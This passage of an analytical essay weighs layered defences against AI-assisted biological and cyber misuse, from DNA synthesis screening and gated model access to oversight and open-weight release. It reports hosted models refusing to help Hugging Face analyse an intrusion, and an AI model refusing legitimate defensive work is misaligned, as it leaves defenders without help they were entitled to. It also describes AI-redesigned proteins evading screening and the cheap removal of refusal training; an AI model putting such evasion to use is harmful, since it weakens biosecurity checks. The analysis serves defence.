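The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy also doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments that the journal *Science* collected from biosecurity experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warned that people can also modify existing DNA instead of synthesizing it, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

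Britain has published DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, and the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026). Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that U.S. rules could spread in practice because foreign suppliers want American customers. A U.S. Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

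Complete coverage matters because a buyer needs only one supplier to fill an order, whereas an attacker has to get past every layer of a defense. Ten suppliers that all screen form one layer, and a buyer can avoid it by ordering from an eleventh that doesn't. Monrad and colleagues hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen and 90 percent will recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen, nine in ten of those catch a particular dangerous order, and the buyer can't tell the suppliers apart, a supplier chosen at random will refuse the order 72 percent of the time.

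A buyer who kept trying would eventually succeed if refusal were the only consequence. If each supplier that refuses also reports the order, there is a 72 percent chance that the authorities receive at least one report before the buyer succeeds. Reporting therefore makes repeated attempts to order DNA risky. This is also why Monrad and colleagues want policies to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers have weak screening.

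### The tools that missed the same redesigned proteins

In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and their partners tested whether AI protein design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognized them. Thousands of rewritten versions got through (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*). The study tested the screening software and did not show that the redesigned proteins would work.

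Before publishing, the team spent ten months quietly fixing the problem and sent a patch to DNA suppliers around the world (Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*). A fix like this is possible because the tools are made by a few groups that know one another.

The weakness affected several tools because most suppliers' software screens orders the same way, by measuring how closely they resemble known dangerous sequences. This shared method is a common cause of failure, much like the TCP flaw that affected unrelated operating systems.

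Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, retested four repaired tools on fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two detected the fragments well without further changes. The third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that it may be hard for current design tools to make a protein that both works and escapes the updated software.

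The retest is encouraging, but it used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged in the earlier study. It therefore shows that cutting up a recognizable sequence doesn't hide it from the better tools, but it is much weaker evidence about sequences that were already hard to recognize. Several of the researchers also work for DNA suppliers or companies that make screening software, so they have both the expertise to run such a test and a stake in its result. Outsiders must apply to see the data because it could help an attacker.

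Wittmann and colleagues expect the method to weaken as design tools improve, and they want software that predicts what a sequence does, but none is ready for routine use. For very short sequences, they think screeners will probably also need other evidence, such as the customer's identity and other orders. That evidence would make the check more diverse, because redesigning a protein doesn't change who is buying it.

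The new U.S. policy may add a shared weakness while removing others. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them, write the standards, and test the screeners and suppliers. This should improve screening at the weakest suppliers. But if a threat is missing from NIST's list, every certified supplier may miss it, and NIST's tests may not reveal the gap. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", so one budget cut could weaken them all.

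### Limited access to the strongest cyber capabilities

Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs no special materials. The nearest substitute is to restrict the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do by vetting the defenders who get fuller access. The company still decides who gets access, but the protection depends on what those outside defenders do with their head start over attackers.

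Suppose a model can find a flaw in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. If network owners repair 10 percent of the remaining vulnerable computers each month, 53 percent are still vulnerable when the attackers catch up. If they repair 30 percent a month, 12 percent are. Doubling the head start to a year at the slower rate leaves 28 percent vulnerable, so in this example tripling the repair rate helps more than doubling the head start.

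Limiting access can also keep out people who need it. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyze July's intrusion, so it used a freely available model instead. That model's success suggests that some useful cyber capability is already beyond any company's access controls. The published record doesn't show how many attacks vetting has prevented or how many defenders it has slowed down.

Vetting for AI access and customer checks at DNA suppliers may share a weakness too. If both accept a university affiliation as proof of good faith, a dishonest employee of a respected university could pass both.

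### Public oversight

Governments and outside assessors can make developers keep their own layers in working order. Their powers vary widely:

- **European Union:** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines.
- **Illinois:** The state has written audits into law.
- **White House accord:** The agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without legal penalty.
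- **Embedded evaluators:** Apollo Research is to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company, with access that an outside tester would lack.

These arrangements add less independence than their number suggests. An auditor who reads a company's test results will probably miss whatever the tests missed, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing for information about MCAS. The Commission's power to evaluate models is therefore more valuable than its power to demand documents, provided it has the staff and uses tests that the developer didn't design.

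Outside testers can also share suppliers. Irregular, the contractor whose environment had an open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, also worked for OpenAI. An auditor who hired the same contractor would not add an independent check.

Whistleblower protection can help information reach regulators without passing through the company's management. For example, an employee who knows that a monitor was off can report something that no official test result would show. When Rethink Priorities asked for ideas about layers of defense against AI catastrophes, one reply listed whistleblower protection alongside regulators, information sharing and clear liability.

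### Pressures that reach every layer

Competition can weaken layers in different industries at the same time. Gammack writes that DNA suppliers who skip screening may win orders, and that AI companies that test longest may lose customers. Governments also feel competitive pressure when they fear driving an industry abroad. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules meant to restrain them.

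Binding rules can reduce this pressure by imposing the same costs on every competitor, which may be why some companies want them. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The AI companies would bear little of the cost, so their signing is weak evidence of how they would respond to equally strict rules on their own models.

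Better AI also puts pressure on several layers at once. Monrad and colleagues report that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs. Someone who gets past a model's safeguards can then use the model's help with the next step, so when the safeguards fail, the later layer faces a more capable opponent.

Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one dangerous attempt in 100, and DNA screening misses 5 percent of dangerous orders in general but 20 percent of those prepared with the model's help. Multiplying the 1 percent and 5 percent rates gives 5 successes in 10,000 attempts, but the true figure is 20. Testing DNA screening only against buyers without the model's help would hide the difference.

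### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model's learned parameters and run it themselves, so its developer can't check users' accounts, block answers, watch for misuse or ban anyone. Refusal training comes with the model, but Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can remove it cheaply. They consider some changes, such as removing dangerous knowledge from the model, harder to undo.

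Publishing the weights disables nearly all the developer's layers at once. Suppose those layers let through one attempt in 100, and layers outside the company let through one in ten of the attempts that reach them. If the two groups fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If release disables all the developer's layers, one in ten succeeds, a hundred times as many, even though the outside layers are unchanged. Theft or a leak has the same effect on a closed model, so the developer's other layers depend on keeping the weights secure.

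Keeping one model closed helps only until an open model can do the same things, which can happen quickly. Bernardi and colleagues report that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3. As more companies train such models, more of them choose their own safeguards, and some release models without any.

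Open models also have benefits that restrictions would remove, including outside scrutiny and the kind of help that Hugging Face needed. Bernardi and colleagues argue that stronger adaptation would let society keep more of those benefits at an acceptable risk. Adaptation works only if the outside layers are ready when the developer releases the weights. A developer can withdraw a dangerous feature from its service within hours, but it can't recall a downloaded model. Hospitals, software makers and DNA suppliers need months or years to prepare.
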